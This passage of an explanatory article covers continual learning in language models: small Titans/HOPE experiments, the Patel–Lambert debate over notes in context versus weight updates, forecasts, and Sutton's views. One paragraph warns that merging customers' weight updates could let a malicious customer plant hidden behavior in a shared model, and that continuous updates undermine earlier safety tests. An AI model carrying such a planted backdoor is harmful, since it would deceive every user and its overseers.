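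The tests were also small. The largest HOPE model had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers also added the multi-speed blocks to an already trained Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, either run would cost about $2,000 with ordinary training, roughly 8,000 times less than the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier cost example. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has said future Gemini models could use Titans, but a result from a model this small is little evidence of whether they would benefit.

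### Can written notes replace learning?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that models need to learn on the job. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he rated language models at 5 out of 10 for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and complained that they stayed at that level. A human editor improves by noticing small things every day, but a model's user can only keep rewriting its instructions.

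Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letter. One pupil tries to play, fails, and writes notes for the next pupil, who has never played either. Nobody who has only read the notes will play well at the first attempt, however good the notes become. Patel also said that after the coding agent Claude Code condensed its context, it would sometimes undo an improvement they had made together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

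Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In his view, models already adapt quickly to what is in their context, but people don't give them enough context. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which would have fit in the context of a model available in 2025. He expected models to handle such material better in 2026, and the result to feel like rapid learning by 2027.

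*Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how long a model could keep adding notes to its context before running out of space. In its example, a model with a context of 1 million tokens keeps half of it free for the current task and fills the rest with short notes, while longer documents stay on disk. If the model completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about each, the space lasts 50 days. The paper argues that by then a better model will be available to take over the notes and condense them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 arrived 84 days after Fable 5, so the notes would have run out of space. At 1,000 tokens a day, they would have taken up only 84,000 tokens.

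Writing good notes is harder than storing them, because the model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself would not know. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training this skill directly. One copy does a task and writes notes, and new copies use them on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward depends on the combined performance of all the copies, minus a small penalty for the length of the notes. The author had not tested this proposal.

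The experiments support Lambert's view on facts and Patel's on skills. Models use a fact in their context much more reliably than one learned through fine-tuning, and retrieval easily beat every weight-changing method on half a million Wikidata questions. But better harnesses mostly made models more reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally, and Tiwari and colleagues likewise note that prompts alone usually can't match the gains from changing the weights. Which of them is right about Patel's editing work depends on how much of an editor's taste can be written down.

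The investment firm a16z's *Why we need continual learning* lists other cases where context may not be enough, including new discoveries in mathematics and contests against an adversary. Mathematics now looks like a poor example. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI has since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He credits such results to great persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields. Neither obviously requires a model to keep what it learned from the previous problem.

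Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position in a reply to the original Dwarkesh Podcast essay. People at work notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thought models were worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but that they were improving at both. He also thought that some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had made this an easy-to-use feature. Composer's broken tool calls illustrate the first weakness, because a system that can't reliably tell success from failure will learn the wrong lesson.

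### How hard the problem is

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", but he did not describe the evidence. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to the publication Transformer.

Patel was more cautious in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expected an AI laboratory to release something it called continual learning in 2026, but human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He illustrated human-level learning with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. When an AI researcher said one could easily train a model to do that, Patel replied that the biologist's job contains hundreds of such small judgements, which differ between laboratories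 and from day to day, and that building a training program for each would not be worth it.

Researchers outside the biggest companies still regarded continual learning as unsolved in September 2026. On the panel with O'Neill, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra named a failure to solve it as one possible reason superintelligence might not arrive by 2036, but thought this unlikely (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). According to 张, Millidge said companies keep training new base models because a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving. The panelists expected the interval between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

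Cursor nearly meets the test of speed, but it is far from meeting Liu's. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb the lesson without forgetting old ones. At Cursor, engineers chose the rewards and had to fix them when training went wrong.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and that the field needs a different kind of system. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn from their own experience for as long as they operate. The two argue that because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, an agent's picture of it will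 always be approximate, so the agent has to keep updating it.

Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units to random values. This mainly addresses loss of plasticity, the declining ability to learn anything new. It is less clear how resetting units would protect what a language model already knows. Synthetic documents have been one of the more successful ways of teaching a model new facts, though Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their criticism is stronger for an agent such as a robot, because its designers can't describe in advance most of what it will encounter.

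### What would follow if models learned on the job

Patel has changed his mind about who would benefit. In December 2025 he expected no runaway winner, because rivals would soon copy the first working version and the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others had missed. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from 2026, he expected the leading model's advantage to grow. The best model would attract the most difficult work and learn the most from it, and a customer who switched would lose the equivalent of an employee with months of experience. He predicted that laboratories would offer discounts to customers who let models train on their sessions, and might withhold their best models from those who didn't.

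He distinguished between updating one customer's weights and merging many customers' lessons into a shared model. Cursor's loop resembles the second, but it pools rewards rather than separately trained copies. Merging whole sets of updated weights is probably harder, and it would give a malicious customer a way to plant hidden behavior in everyone's model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that continuous updates would also make earlier safety tests less reliable.

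Patel's larger change of mind was about whether automated AI researchers could discover how to learn like people while lacking a child's ability to learn. In December 2025, he found this "super implausible". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, had already argued the opposite in a comment on the June essay. He gave even odds that models would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. He imagined that the first methods would be clumsy, with developers adding a fine-tuning run every week and later every day, much as Cursor now does with reinforcement learning.

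By November 13, 2026, Patel largely agreed. He now expected superintelligence by 2030, mainly because AI had become so good at problems with checkable answers and much of AI research consists of such problems. He still thought that models learned poorly, but he no longer treated this as a barrier to rapid progress and instead expected such progress to fix it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published eleven days later, he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but still could not do his video editor's job.

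Lambert (2026) agrees that progress will be rapid but disagrees with the conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research within a few years. He argues that this would make experiments much easier to run without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Continual learning is a fair test of this disagreement. Faster experiments would certainly help with the parts of the problem that can be checked, such as how much a model forgets after its hundredth update. They would help less in deciding what a model should learn from a customer who stopped using it.
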